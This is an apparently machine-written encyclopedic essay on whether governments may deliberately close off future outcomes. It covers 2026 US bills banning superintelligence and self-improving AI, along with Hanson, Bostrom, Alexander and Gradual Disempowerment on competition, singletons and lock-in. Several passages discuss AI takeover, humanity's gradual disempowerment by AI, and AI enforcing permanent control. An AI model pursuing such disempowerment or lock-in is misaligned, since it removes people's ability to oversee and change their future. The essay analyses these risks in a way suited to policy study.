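# Whether governments may deliberately restrict the range of possible futures

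## What it means to restrict possible futures

A restriction of possible futures is a rule or institution meant to make some long-run outcomes unreachable, or much less likely, for future people. Philosophers and economists have debated for some time whether governments may impose one, and legislators have recently joined the debate. Much of it concerns self-modifying technology, which can redesign itself or its successors, such as AI that improves AI or minds that edit their own motives. Some writers fear that this technology could lead to a strange or irreversible outcome that nobody chose. Others doubt that anyone knows enough to pick which futures to exclude, and think that a power able to exclude them would be the greater danger.

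### A ban on machines that design their successors

On 23 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that came into being.

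The Sanders-Casar bill has a separate provision on AI that builds AI. In the sponsors' press release, published as the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said the bill would also halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". He neither gave an end date for that halt nor called it permanent. A bill from Representative Ro Khanna, the Human Control Over AI Act, would forbid AI that improves itself for as long as the country lacks federal safeguards, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also describes the ban as temporary. A permanent ban on AI that builds its successors would therefore combine the target of Khanna's ban with the duration that Sanders and Casar chose for superintelligence.

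The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a more capable successor, which then designs another. Nobody claims to have built this in its full form, so a legislator who bans it now is acting on a forecast. BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, both say it is not yet happening, although their systems already speed up research on new models.

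### Side effect and aim

Nearly every law makes some futures less likely. A government that builds railways instead of canals, or sends every child to school, changes what its citizens' great-grandchildren will inherit, though it rarely has them in mind. The essay *The Choice Transition* gives the example of people in the 1870s, who were hardly hoping to leave behind a world of nuclear weapons, social media and climate change but did a great deal to bring it about. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, attribute much of this pattern to competition. Farming societies grew larger than hunter-gatherer societies and gradually killed them off, whether or not people preferred farming as a way of life. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one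 would have chosen.

A restriction, in the sense used here, is meant to exclude certain futures. One test is whether lawmakers would consider the law a failure if the unwanted outcome happened anyway. A tax on electricity may slow the training of AI systems, but its purpose is to raise revenue, and it succeeds if it does that. The Sanders–Casar bill would fail completely if someone built a superintelligence while it was in force. In practice, motives can be mixed. Some people will support the electricity tax because it slows AI, and they may not say so.

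Later people lose an option whether an earlier government closes it off deliberately or by accident. The distinction still matters because only a deliberate restriction has officials whose job is to exclude the outcome. They will keep looking for new routes to it and closing them, and will ask for more powers when the old ones fall short.

### What a restriction covers and how long it lasts

Governments can try to prevent an event, a kind of agent or technology, or a change in values. People usually fear an event, such as a pandemic from a laboratory, a coup, or the end of the species. Acting after the event is too late, so lawmakers tend to ban the technology that might cause it, which also prohibits harmless uses. How many harmless uses are prohibited depends on the wording. The Sanders–Casar summary covers systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, while the press release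 describes systems that exceed people across most domains, which is a higher standard. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they would ban.

A change in values is a stranger thing to try to prevent. Value drift is change over time in what the people or agents who shape the world care about, whether or not the change is for the better. It differs from learning, which changes beliefs. In a talk that the Foresight Institute published as *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that ordinary decision theory separates beliefs, which should change as one learns, from values, which it assumes are fixed. An agent that fits this theory has a reason to resist any change in its values, because its later self would pursue something else. Actual people, however,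 are often glad in hindsight that their values changed.

Restrictions also differ in how long they last. A moratorium, such as Khanna's, is a ban with an end date or a stated condition for lifting it. The condition largely determines how long the ban lasts, since a ban that lasts until safeguards exist will last forever if no one writes them. A revisable rule has no end date, but a later legislature can repeal it in the ordinary way. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* rightly separates the bill's permanent ban from its temporary freeze on other advanced AI. But a later Congress could repeal even the permanent ban, because it would be an ordinary act of Congress. To bind that later Congress, the sponsors would need entrenchment, which means making a rule harder to repeal than ordinary law, or even impossible to repeal.

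Lock-in goes further than any legal restriction. It is a state in which some values, rules or rulers have become practically impossible to change for a very long time. Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of a totalitarian regime that uses AI to find and suppress its opponents, or that hands control to AI systems which, unlike human heirs, can reliably keep pursuing the same goals. A restriction can last a long time without being locked in. Clarke and Whittlestone note that Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns largely eliminated firearms and kept a social order dominated by samurai for over 200 years. But the restriction on firearms lasted only until the threat of Western colonisation forced the country to take them up again.

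A world order with no outsiders would be best able to enforce a worldwide restriction on possible futures, and most likely to make it irreversible. The standard term for such an order is a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world government could be a singleton. So could a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone follows because those who follow it favour one another. Bostrom notes that a badly run state may lose people to emigration or fall behind its rivals, but a bad singleton would face neither check. He thinks that with good enough surveillance, a singleton might be stable for ever.

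The two scales combine as follows, with some real cases and some invented ones.

| Aimed at | Moratorium | Revisable rule | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event | A pause on research that could start a pandemic, pending new safety rules | An ordinary criminal law against overthrowing the government | A singleton that can stop any challenge to itself |
| An agent or technology | Khanna's ban on self-improving AI | The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence | A stable global regime that blocks all further technical change |
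| A change in values | A ten-year ban on implants that edit motives | Compulsory teaching of a national creed | A ruler, human or machine, that settles what later people may care about |

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to drastically and permanently ruin its prospects of developing in a desirable way. If such a risk comes true, the result is an existential catastrophe. This could be extinction, or permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never comes near the limits of what technology could do. Bostrom includes a global regime that blocks technical change among these catastrophes. Because he counts any intelligent life that originates on Earth as "humanity", having descendants who no longer belonged to the human species would not in itself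 be a catastrophe, but permanently preventing every such change might be. A restriction can therefore cause the sort of loss that its supporters want to prevent.

### Hanson's *Regulating Infinity*

Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, identified value change as a target of regulation in a short 2014 essay, *Regulating Infinity*. He wrote that economists know the usual dispute well, in which one side finds more and more problems that a capable government could manage and the other expects regulators to fall into capture, corruption and needless cost. He had noticed a rationale among futurists that was on neither side's list, which he called "stopping preference change".

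Generations have always fought over whose values should prevail. In Hanson's view, this conflict has stayed limited because values have so far changed only mildly within one lifetime. He gives three reasons to expect it to worsen. Longer lives would mean more generations alive at once, with a wider range of values among them. Faster economic and social change would also change values faster, as people adapt to new conditions. Values themselves may become more plastic, through stronger advertising and schooling or through direct rewiring of the brain, though he considers this trend less certain than the other two. The old would then disapprove of the young more often, while holding a smaller share of influence.

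Self-modifying technology would make change faster and values more plastic. AI that designs better AI shortens the time between generations of agents, so a person might live to see many generations of successors. A mind that can edit its own motives can change its values without upbringing or persuasion. Hanson describes the single machine in the familiar AI takeover story as a descendant with a high growth rate and plastic values, because it gains power very quickly while its values drift away from ones that had seemed friendly.

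*The Future of Values* explains why letting parents control their children's values would not keep a population's values from changing. Suppose that genetic technology let all parents match their children's values perfectly to their own. Some parents would still have more children than others, and the population's values would drift towards theirs. To stop that, somebody would have to control how many descendants each kind of parent leaves, which is a far larger power than choosing the values of one's own children.

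Hanson dismisses the remedy he attributes to these futurists, which is rule over the world by a superintelligent computer. He compares them to the advocates of totalitarianism a century ago, who also promised better management and said the change was coming regardless. Some readers thought it unfair to call AI systems our descendants. He answered that being made of metal, or in a factory, can't be what troubles people, and that the features that matter are growth rate and plasticity. This is a good answer to someone who worries that our successors will care about the wrong things, but a weaker one to someone who expects the machines to kill the people now alive, because a victim can object to being killed without a theory of how values change.

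He is sceptical of regulation but discusses it only briefly. He accepts that the conflict is real and will probably grow, and he finds it plausible that many people will want government to prevent it. He doubts that a sudden takeover is likely, or that drifting values usually lead to the worst case. He thinks present societies cannot coordinate well enough to control value change across generations usefully, and he is not sure the benefits would outweigh the harms if they could. He offers this as an opinion and does not try to measure the benefits or the harms. His later work on world government and culture extends these doubts.

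### Two senses of "legitimate"

Someone who calls a restriction illegitimate may mean that governments should not pursue such an aim, or that this particular government has no right to pursue it. Answering one objection does not answer the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* sets out the main competing views about the proper aims of law. One is the harm principle, which goes back to John Stuart Mill. In Joel Feinberg's version, effectively preventing harm to people other than the person restrained is always a good reason for a criminal law, provided that no equally effective means would do less damage to other values. Legal moralists, the best known of whom is the British judge Patrick Devlin, hold that an act's immorality is itself a reason to forbid it, though privacy, liberty or the bad effects of enforcement may outweigh that reason.

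The aim of a law against causing human extinction easily passes Feinberg's test. A ban on a technology passes if the technology is dangerous enough and nothing milder would do. The test is much harder to apply to changes in values. If people three centuries from now had come to care nothing for music or friendship, by small steps that each of them welcomed, it would be difficult to say who had been harmed. A government that wanted to rule out such a change would probably have to argue, as Devlin did, that it is wrong in itself. Devlin's own use of that argument is a reason for caution. He measured morality by how widely and strongly people held a belief, so he counted homosexuality as a wrong in the Britain of around 1960, even though he thought the law should tolerate it. Few of his successors accept that measure.

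The other complaint concerns the right to rule. In *Justification and Legitimacy* (2012), the philosopher A. John Simmons distinguishes a state's justification from its legitimacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he holds that the state is justified if having one is morally better than having none, but that a particular state can impose a duty to obey only on people who have actually consented to it. Simmons is writing about states, but the distinction also applies to bans. It might be very good if no one ever built a superintelligence, and there might still be nobody with the authority to forbid it. Sanders and Casar want American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, which would affect billions of people who never consented to the authority of the US Congress, as well as people not yet born, who have not consented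 to any government.

Joseph Raz argues that an authority is legitimate if people do better at acting on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. This test doesn't require consent, so it would let a government bind people who never agreed to it, but only where the government knows better than they do. Under this test, a regulator's ignorance of the long-run future weakens its claim to authority as well as the case for the rule itself.

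### Four positions

Writers on these questions take four main positions. Some hold that competition will wear away most of what people value unless some power steers it, an argument Bostrom has made about evolution. Others would prevent only the technologies and events that threaten an irreversible catastrophe, and would leave values alone. Hanson and those who agree with him would let values and ways of life change, because they distrust the people who would be in control more than they fear undirected change. The fourth group would restrict only what would close off later choices, in order to preserve option value, which is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

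## The argument that unguided competition will destroy what people value

One argument for steering the long-run future comes from natural selection. Whoever copies themselves or gathers resources fastest will end up controlling most of the world, and they may not care about friendship or music, or feel anything at all. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued that if competition is leading to a terrible outcome, only a singleton (a single decision-making authority at the highest level) could change its course. Later writers have made similar arguments that assume less exotic technology, and some now apply them to AI.

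### Why past progress is weak evidence

Bostrom begins with what he calls the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. On this view, past progress is good evidence that the processes behind it will keep producing desirable results. Evolution has produced minds from single cells, and in the past few centuries technology and culture have brought longer lives and higher incomes.

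Bostrom's first objection is that we may have been lucky. Even if life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began before intelligent observers evolved, the observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken run of success. We would see the same record whether life's prospects were good or dreadful, so we cannot infer those prospects from the record alone. His second objection, which takes up most of the paper, is that a trend can stop. Even if the rise of intelligent life was almost inevitable, the conditions that favoured it may not last. Bostrom says we have no strong reason to believe either that evolution will go wrong or that it won't.

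### Unconscious economies and joyless work

His first scenario begins with mind uploading, a hypothetical technology that would scan a human brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. An uploaded person could make many copies of herself. In time, engineers learn to separate the parts of a mind, such as its skill with numbers or language, and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload who needs to do accounts can then rent an arithmetic module instead of maintaining her own arithmetic skills. Later she rents a language module, and eventually one that makes her personal decisions. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, as some people enjoy growing their own vegetables, but they are less efficient than the others and gradually lose out to them.

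The process could end with an economy of modules trading with each other, in which nothing is conscious. It might be far richer and cleverer than ours, but nobody would be there to benefit. Bostrom thinks a conscious machine could matter as much as a person, so he does not object to machines replacing flesh. He compares the modules to companies and states, which are very complex but valued by most of us only for what they do for the people in them.

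This scenario assumes that breaking minds up is efficient. Bostrom admits that it may not be, because arithmetic and language modules might have to fit each other so closely that the most productive unit is something like a whole human mind. He answers that this design may be best only for brains made of neurons, and that we have no compelling reason to expect the same of computers. The scenario also assumes that consciousness gives a worker no advantage, and nobody knows whether that is true.

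In the second scenario, everyone stays conscious but nobody has any fun. Our taste for love, jokes, sport and conversation helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. It may not help our successors, who might do best by working without pause to make tiny improvements in some measure of output.

People do not yet have as many children as selection now favours. Our desires suit earlier conditions, and people who behave differently have not had time to multiply and replace the rest. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but hardly any men do. The Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control, average nine children per woman, but even they need many years to raise each generation. Uploads could copy themselves at once, and Bostrom thinks their population might double in days or less.

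Average income rises only while the economy grows faster than the population. If an economy doubled every year, far faster than any does today, and its population of uploads doubled every week (both figures are invented), then after ten weeks there would be 1,024 times as many uploads but only about 1.14 times as much output. Income per head would have fallen to roughly a nine-hundredth of its starting level. In practice, copying would slow once most uploads could barely afford to run. Settling space would not help for long, because even settlers travelling at the speed of light could not add resources exponentially. Bostrom infers that the prosperity of the last two centuries depends partly on slow reproduction, and that an upload might not be able to afford to spend time on poetry.

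Our Ice Age ancestors already did many things like dancing and joking, so these habits have not survived merely because evolution lacked the time to remove them. One evolutionary explanation is that they work as signals. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is fit, because an unfit bird could not grow and maintain one, and people likewise show off with wit or expensive parties. An optimist might hope that art and play would survive for this reason, but Bostrom doubts that it would save much. A lot of display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would also give better evidence of its qualities than a poem, much as lenders now rely on bank statements rather than a customer's watch. He also gives military bravado as an example of an extravagant display that is hardly worth keeping.

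### Extinction and a shrinking share

Bostrom calls those who remain conscious and keep doing things for their own sake "eudaemonic agents". They might be outcompeted in two ways. Competitors might take their resources until no eudaemonic agents survive. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the world's population and wealth falls towards zero. Bostrom counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because the competitors would be using resources that could have supported good lives.

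The two outcomes call for very different amounts of restriction. To keep a conscious community alive, a government might only need to defend it and enforce its property rights. Saving the resources that the community does not own would require someone to limit everyone else's growth, including in parts of space that nobody has claimed yet. Someone who believes that we owe nothing to people who will never exist could think this second task unnecessary and be content with a small, safe, flourishing community.

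### Preventing unwanted minds

If the default course of evolution is bad, Bostrom sees only two ways to avoid it. The more obvious is to prevent non-eudaemonic agents from arising. Uploads could easily eliminate almost all random mutation by checking each copy of themselves against the original many times before running it. But minds also change by learning, growing up, acquiring new abilities and combining with other minds, and nobody can fully predict the results. To exclude every unwanted result, a government might have to ban experiments on oneself and any reorganisation of society. Bostrom calls this a "fossilized world" and thinks it undesirable in itself.

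Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up all leisure if that helped them to multiply. Their descendants would take over even if no new mutant appeared, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them. He keeps a minor role for prevention where the harm is clear and the burden is small, such as a law against building powerful AI whose goals are hostile to human values. The recent bills to ban superintelligence are similar, though they would ban such systems whatever their goals.

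### Changing what succeeds

Bostrom's preferred remedy is to change which kinds of agent do well. Laws and customs already affect this, since they determine what people can gain from different kinds of behaviour. A government could ban outsourcing by uploads, but it would lose everything that outsourcing does efficiently. Bostrom would rather tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a conscious mind produces 100 units a year and a bundle of rented modules produces 130. If both reinvest what they earn, the modules grow faster. A 25% tax on the modules leaves them with 97.5 units, so the conscious mind does slightly better. Uploads would still rent modules for tasks where the advantage was much larger than 30%. This tax forbids nothing, but it still restricts possible futures, because its purpose is to stop conscious minds from dying out.

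Bostrom would restrain only the agents that threaten to leave less for eudaemonic ones. Most other species do us no serious harm and many are useful, and unconscious agents could be useful too. If unconscious robots made the economy a hundred times larger, conscious people might hold a tenth of it instead of nearly all and still be about ten times richer.

Bostrom gives three replies to a possible free-market objection that government is unnecessary here because people who value conscious life could pay for it themselves, as they now pay for holidays. First, property rights may fail, because powerful agents could rob the others or obtain laws in their own favour. Second, the people paying may come to want something else, or have children who do. Third, the existence of conscious life in the far future is a public good, meaning something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for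 it. A million people may all want it, but each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else.

To apply the tax, the authorities would need to tell conscious minds from unconscious ones that behave the same way and would have a strong incentive to claim the subsidy. He does not resolve this difficulty.

### Why it would take a singleton

If one country adopts the tax and its neighbour does not, conscious minds can remain competitive in the first country, but the neighbour's economy can run on whatever is most productive. If the two economies start at the same size and the neighbour's gains 1% on the first country's every year, it will be about 145 times as large after 500 years. Selection then acts among countries instead of among the minds inside the first country. Bostrom adds that with uploads this could happen very fast, and that a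 country expecting to lose might give up its policy in advance. Only a power with no rivals could safely accept lower productivity, so he concludes that only a singleton could control evolution.

This conclusion holds if the larger neighbour can conquer the first country. Otherwise, the first country keeps its territory and people and loses only the chance to expand. Bostrom questions whether eudaemonic agents could defend themselves in the long run.

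He also describes how some conscious agents might survive without any plan. In a general war over resources, conscious and unconscious agents would probably form mixed alliances rather than line up on opposite sides, and advanced minds might be able to prove that their commitment to an ally was permanent. Conscious members of the winning alliance would then be safe. But that alliance would be a kind of singleton, so he thinks it would be better to create one directly and avoid the war.

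He thinks that a singleton might interfere very little with daily life. He hopes it could avoid the fossilised world by allowing experiments, since it would keep the power to step in if one turned out badly. But the singleton would have to notice the danger while it could still act, and nobody can foresee what new kinds of mind will become, which was also the main difficulty with the other remedy.

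Bostrom presents this analysis as preliminary. He says that even if a singleton were the only remedy, what to promote now would be a separate question, because creating a singleton might increase the risk of permanent global oppression.

### Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*

The blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, made the argument famous among people interested in AI by showing that little of it depends on uploads. He took the name Moloch, an ancient god, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for systems that nobody can leave even though everyone hates them.

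One of Alexander's examples is an island where rats have plenty of food and spend their spare time on art. They breed until there are 10,000 of them and the food runs short. Then one sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Its members leave more offspring than the others, and after some generations no rat makes art. Any group that tries to revive it dies out. Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races and in sweatshops, whose owners cannot raise wages without losing to cheaper rivals. He calls these cases multipolar traps. In each, competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something they value, but once they have all done so, their relative positions are about the same as before and they have lost what they sacrificed.

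He does not think every trap is so severe. Where competition is weaker, people mostly waste effort, as when scientists keep using poor statistical methods because none gains by switching alone. The rats lose everything but survival because they live at the edge of starvation, as Bostrom's uploads eventually would.

Alexander also puts his hope in a single controlling power, a "Gardener" that would rule over everything and pursue human values. An authoritarian state that tried to shelter its own people would probably lose to foreign rivals that accepted no such limits. He also discusses the idea that a king has already won every competition and can ignore the incentives that trap everyone else. Real kings still face competition, because they depend on generals and officials who could replace them. A ruler of the whole world would have no foreign rivals but would still have domestic ones. Bostrom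 wrote that a stable singleton would have to prevent internal challenges as well as external ones.

The reply *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that the essay is too pessimistic, because people can escape the traps if we assume they are 95% selfish rather than completely selfish. This is a fair answer where people stay in a trap only because nobody wants to move first, and a few generous people can start a change. It is a weaker answer to the example of the rats. Generous rats would still leave fewer descendants than the others, so generosity would become rarer along with art.

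### Farming as a precedent

Assadi argues that this has already happened with the spread of farming. Farming won because it fed more people from the same land, although early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi objects that it can't have been a mistake, because no one chose it. Stone Age people had no way to make such a choice together.

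The precedent shows that competition can transform the whole world against most people's wishes, but not that the result is bad in the long run. The descendants of those farmers include everyone who now lives in a rich country, and few of them would go back. Assadi allows for this by defining an evolutionary future as one that almost nobody would have chosen, whether or not it is good. Some writers, including Hanson, doubt that much is lost when values change. Assadi argues only that success in competition and moral worth are different properties. If what succeeds differs even slightly from what is morally best, and the best possible future is far better than a merely good one, competition could deprive us of most of what the future might have been worth.

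The modern world does not look like a struggle for survival, which may seem to count against the argument. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for instance, although it is generally safer, and this does not seem to have put them at a great disadvantage. Assadi gives two reasons to think that this freedom from competitive pressure may be temporary. First, incomes are far above subsistence, but if a given stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, population growth may eventually bring them back down. Second, technology now changes too quickly for any set of practices to spread worldwide before conditions change again. If progress slowed, the most competitive practices could have time to spread.

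### Three conditions that could prevent it

Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of three things. One is a world government, which could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but do harm in the long run. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even one that lasted a million years would exist for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can support life.

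Strong multilateral coordination could also restrain competition, without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for a starting place, moved along by one spot each day, and watched one another for cheating. States find this harder, partly because they hide their strength from each other and can't bind themselves to keep their promises. Rivals might one day build machines together to enforce their treaties, but they would have to trust the code. Assadi cites a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote innocent-looking software for a nuclear disarmament inspection. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

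The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a community ignore its competitors without losing control of its future to them. Some Andaman Islanders still live by hunting and gathering, and one reason may be that for most of history no farmers had ships good enough to reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach, which would protect any inhabitants of one group from competitors in the others.

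From these conditions Assadi derives a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He gives no figures. With invented probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, the lower bound is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.25. The true probability could be higher because a world government, or either of the other conditions, might exist and still fail to prevent the outcome. The estimate assumes that humanity survives and stays in control, so someone who puts the chance of extinction or an AI takeover at 20% would multiply by 0.8, which gives about 0.20.

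The bound also assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are missing. If it is only as likely as not, the bound falls by half, to about 0.13. Fairly confident beliefs are enough to make the bound small, although Assadi says that only someone with very confident beliefs could dismiss the possibility. If each of the three probabilities is 0.2, for example, the bound is 0.008. But this is only a lower bound, so the actual probability could still be large. The later of the three probabilities should also probably be higher than they first seem, since a world that has failed to form a government may also be bad at keeping treaties.

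### *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the worry to AI that improves step by step, without a sudden leap in ability or a machine that plots to seize power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought. An economy that neglected people would lose its workers and its customers. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending is about 70%.

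AI could end the dependence of companies and governments on people. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to one that hands them to faster and cheaper AI systems. As wages shrink, people have less influence as customers. A state that gets its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies can spend their growing wealth on changing laws and opinions. Each change makes the others harder to resist, and competitors eventually displace those who hold out.

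Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but control less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. These correspond closely to Bostrom's shrinking share and extinction. But Bostrom's remedy needs a government that can set the terms of competition, and in *Gradual Disempowerment* governments are under the same pressure as firms. Relying on them to restrict the outcome is therefore risky, and a restriction passed while they still depend on their citizens is more likely to work than one passed later. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process, but they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

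Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that they treat the public as a passive onlooker and describe only feedback loops that make things worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, as the Luddites did by breaking power looms in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did by striking over AI. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union, so that no single path leads to a global and permanent loss of control.

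He is right that a forecast of slow decline should explain why nobody stops it. *Gradual Disempowerment* does discuss resistance, but mostly to say why it would fail. His own examples are mixed, though, and he concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Differences between regions don't show that resistance would last either. If Europe protects its workers and falls far behind, it is in the same position as Bostrom's country with the tax. Resistance would last only if it produced coordination between states or happened somewhere that could defend itself.

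### Competing first and enjoying later

All these versions assume that caring about something other than success makes an agent less successful. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that this disadvantage may be close to zero. Assadi knows of no earlier argument of this kind.

Shulman imagines two civilisations spreading through space from neighbouring stars. One wants to fill the universe with people leading good lives, and the other wants only to expand. Although the second devotes no resources to happiness, the first can expand almost as fast if it waits to create good lives until it has claimed all the territory it can reach. Its probes would need to carry extra instructions, but these would be a minute part of their data. If this slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling ten billion light-years, and chance events along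 the way would matter far more.

The race to reach other galaxies will end, because the universe is expanding and most galaxies are already too far away to reach. A tiny disadvantage therefore need not be fatal, as it would be in an endless race. The instructions also would not have to change during the journey, since computers can compare copies and correct errors far more reliably than living things can.

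The argument works best for a race to claim empty territory that the winners can then hold. In a crowded economy, it may never become safe to stop competing unless defence is much easier than attack. Assadi thinks it is unclear whether technology will eventually favour defence or attack, and whether people would give up present consumption for benefits so far in the future. The agents would also have to keep their values through a long period of behaving as if they had none. Bostrom thought this would be hard to guarantee, because minds change in unforeseen ways as they learn and gain abilities.

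If Shulman is right, governments have less reason to tax or ban efficient behaviour, since people who care about good lives can behave efficiently for now without abandoning that aim. Governments may have more reason to ensure that the aim survives, which could mean restricting changes in values. AI could make that easier. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age or die, and that people might be able to reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted. A civilisation that gave them its most important decisions might keep its values fixed indefinitely. He counts this as humanity choosing its future, even if only a small group had chosen the goals.

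### Whether anyone could stop it

Assadi doubts that trying to prevent an evolutionary future would achieve much. He measures tractability as the probability of the bad outcome if nobody makes an effort, minus the probability if people make the best effort that can reasonably be expected. If, hypothetically, such an effort would reduce the risk from 25% to 24%, tractability is one percentage point. He suspects that the true figure is lower than for more acute risks. The effort could also do harm, since pushing for a world government makes a global tyranny more likely. He suggests that promoting coordination between states may be better.

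He is pessimistic because the theory seems to count against its own remedy. People who believe that competition has shaped history more than decisions have should doubt that their own decisions will stop competition. This is a reason for modesty, but it doesn't mean the attempt must fail. Stone Age people could not have halted farming because they had no way to reach an agreement across a continent. Modern states can reach such agreements, and they did so to limit the CFCs that were damaging the ozone layer, although a refrigerant is much easier to give up than a decisive military or economic advantage.

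## The argument from irreversible catastrophe

Competition would take many generations to erode what people value. A single invention might do as much damage in a week. A government trying to prevent that would only have to stop acts that almost everyone already condemns, without deciding which values ought to survive. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known case for this narrower kind of restriction. It concludes that reliable protection might require watching everyone on Earth, but does not say that governments should do it.

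### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. He thinks we have avoided a black ball through luck rather than through especially careful or wise technology policy.

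Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that it had needed only a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep the method secret without revealing it to them, and others would have found it anyway. Governments would have had to close physics departments, seize glass and batteries, and raid private homes. In this scenario, which Bostrom considers optimistic, he expects that people would still have blown up many cities.

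Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation moves far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". He uses this term for a world like the present one, which he defines by three features. First, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop practically every serious crime before it happens. Second, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

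He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts for over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

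Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when a disaster would be bad enough to justify drastic measures. He thinks that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. But humanity could probably recover from losing 15% of its people, whereas it might never escape a badly run system of worldwide control. The argument from irreversibility therefore requires a stronger hypothesis, which Bostrom mentions but does not pursue, that at some level of technology the default outcome is an existential catastrophe. Someone could accept the weaker hypothesis and reject this one.

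### Four kinds of vulnerability

The battery-and-glass bomb is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction. A more destructive weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because groups such as Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda have already tried to obtain such weapons.

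In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have an incentive to do something terrible. During the Cold War, each superpower could rely on its submarines to retaliate after an attack, so neither had much to gain by striking first. If submarines had been easy to track, each side might have attacked out of fear that the other was about to. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligent AI could create similar incentives, since the leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it was safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

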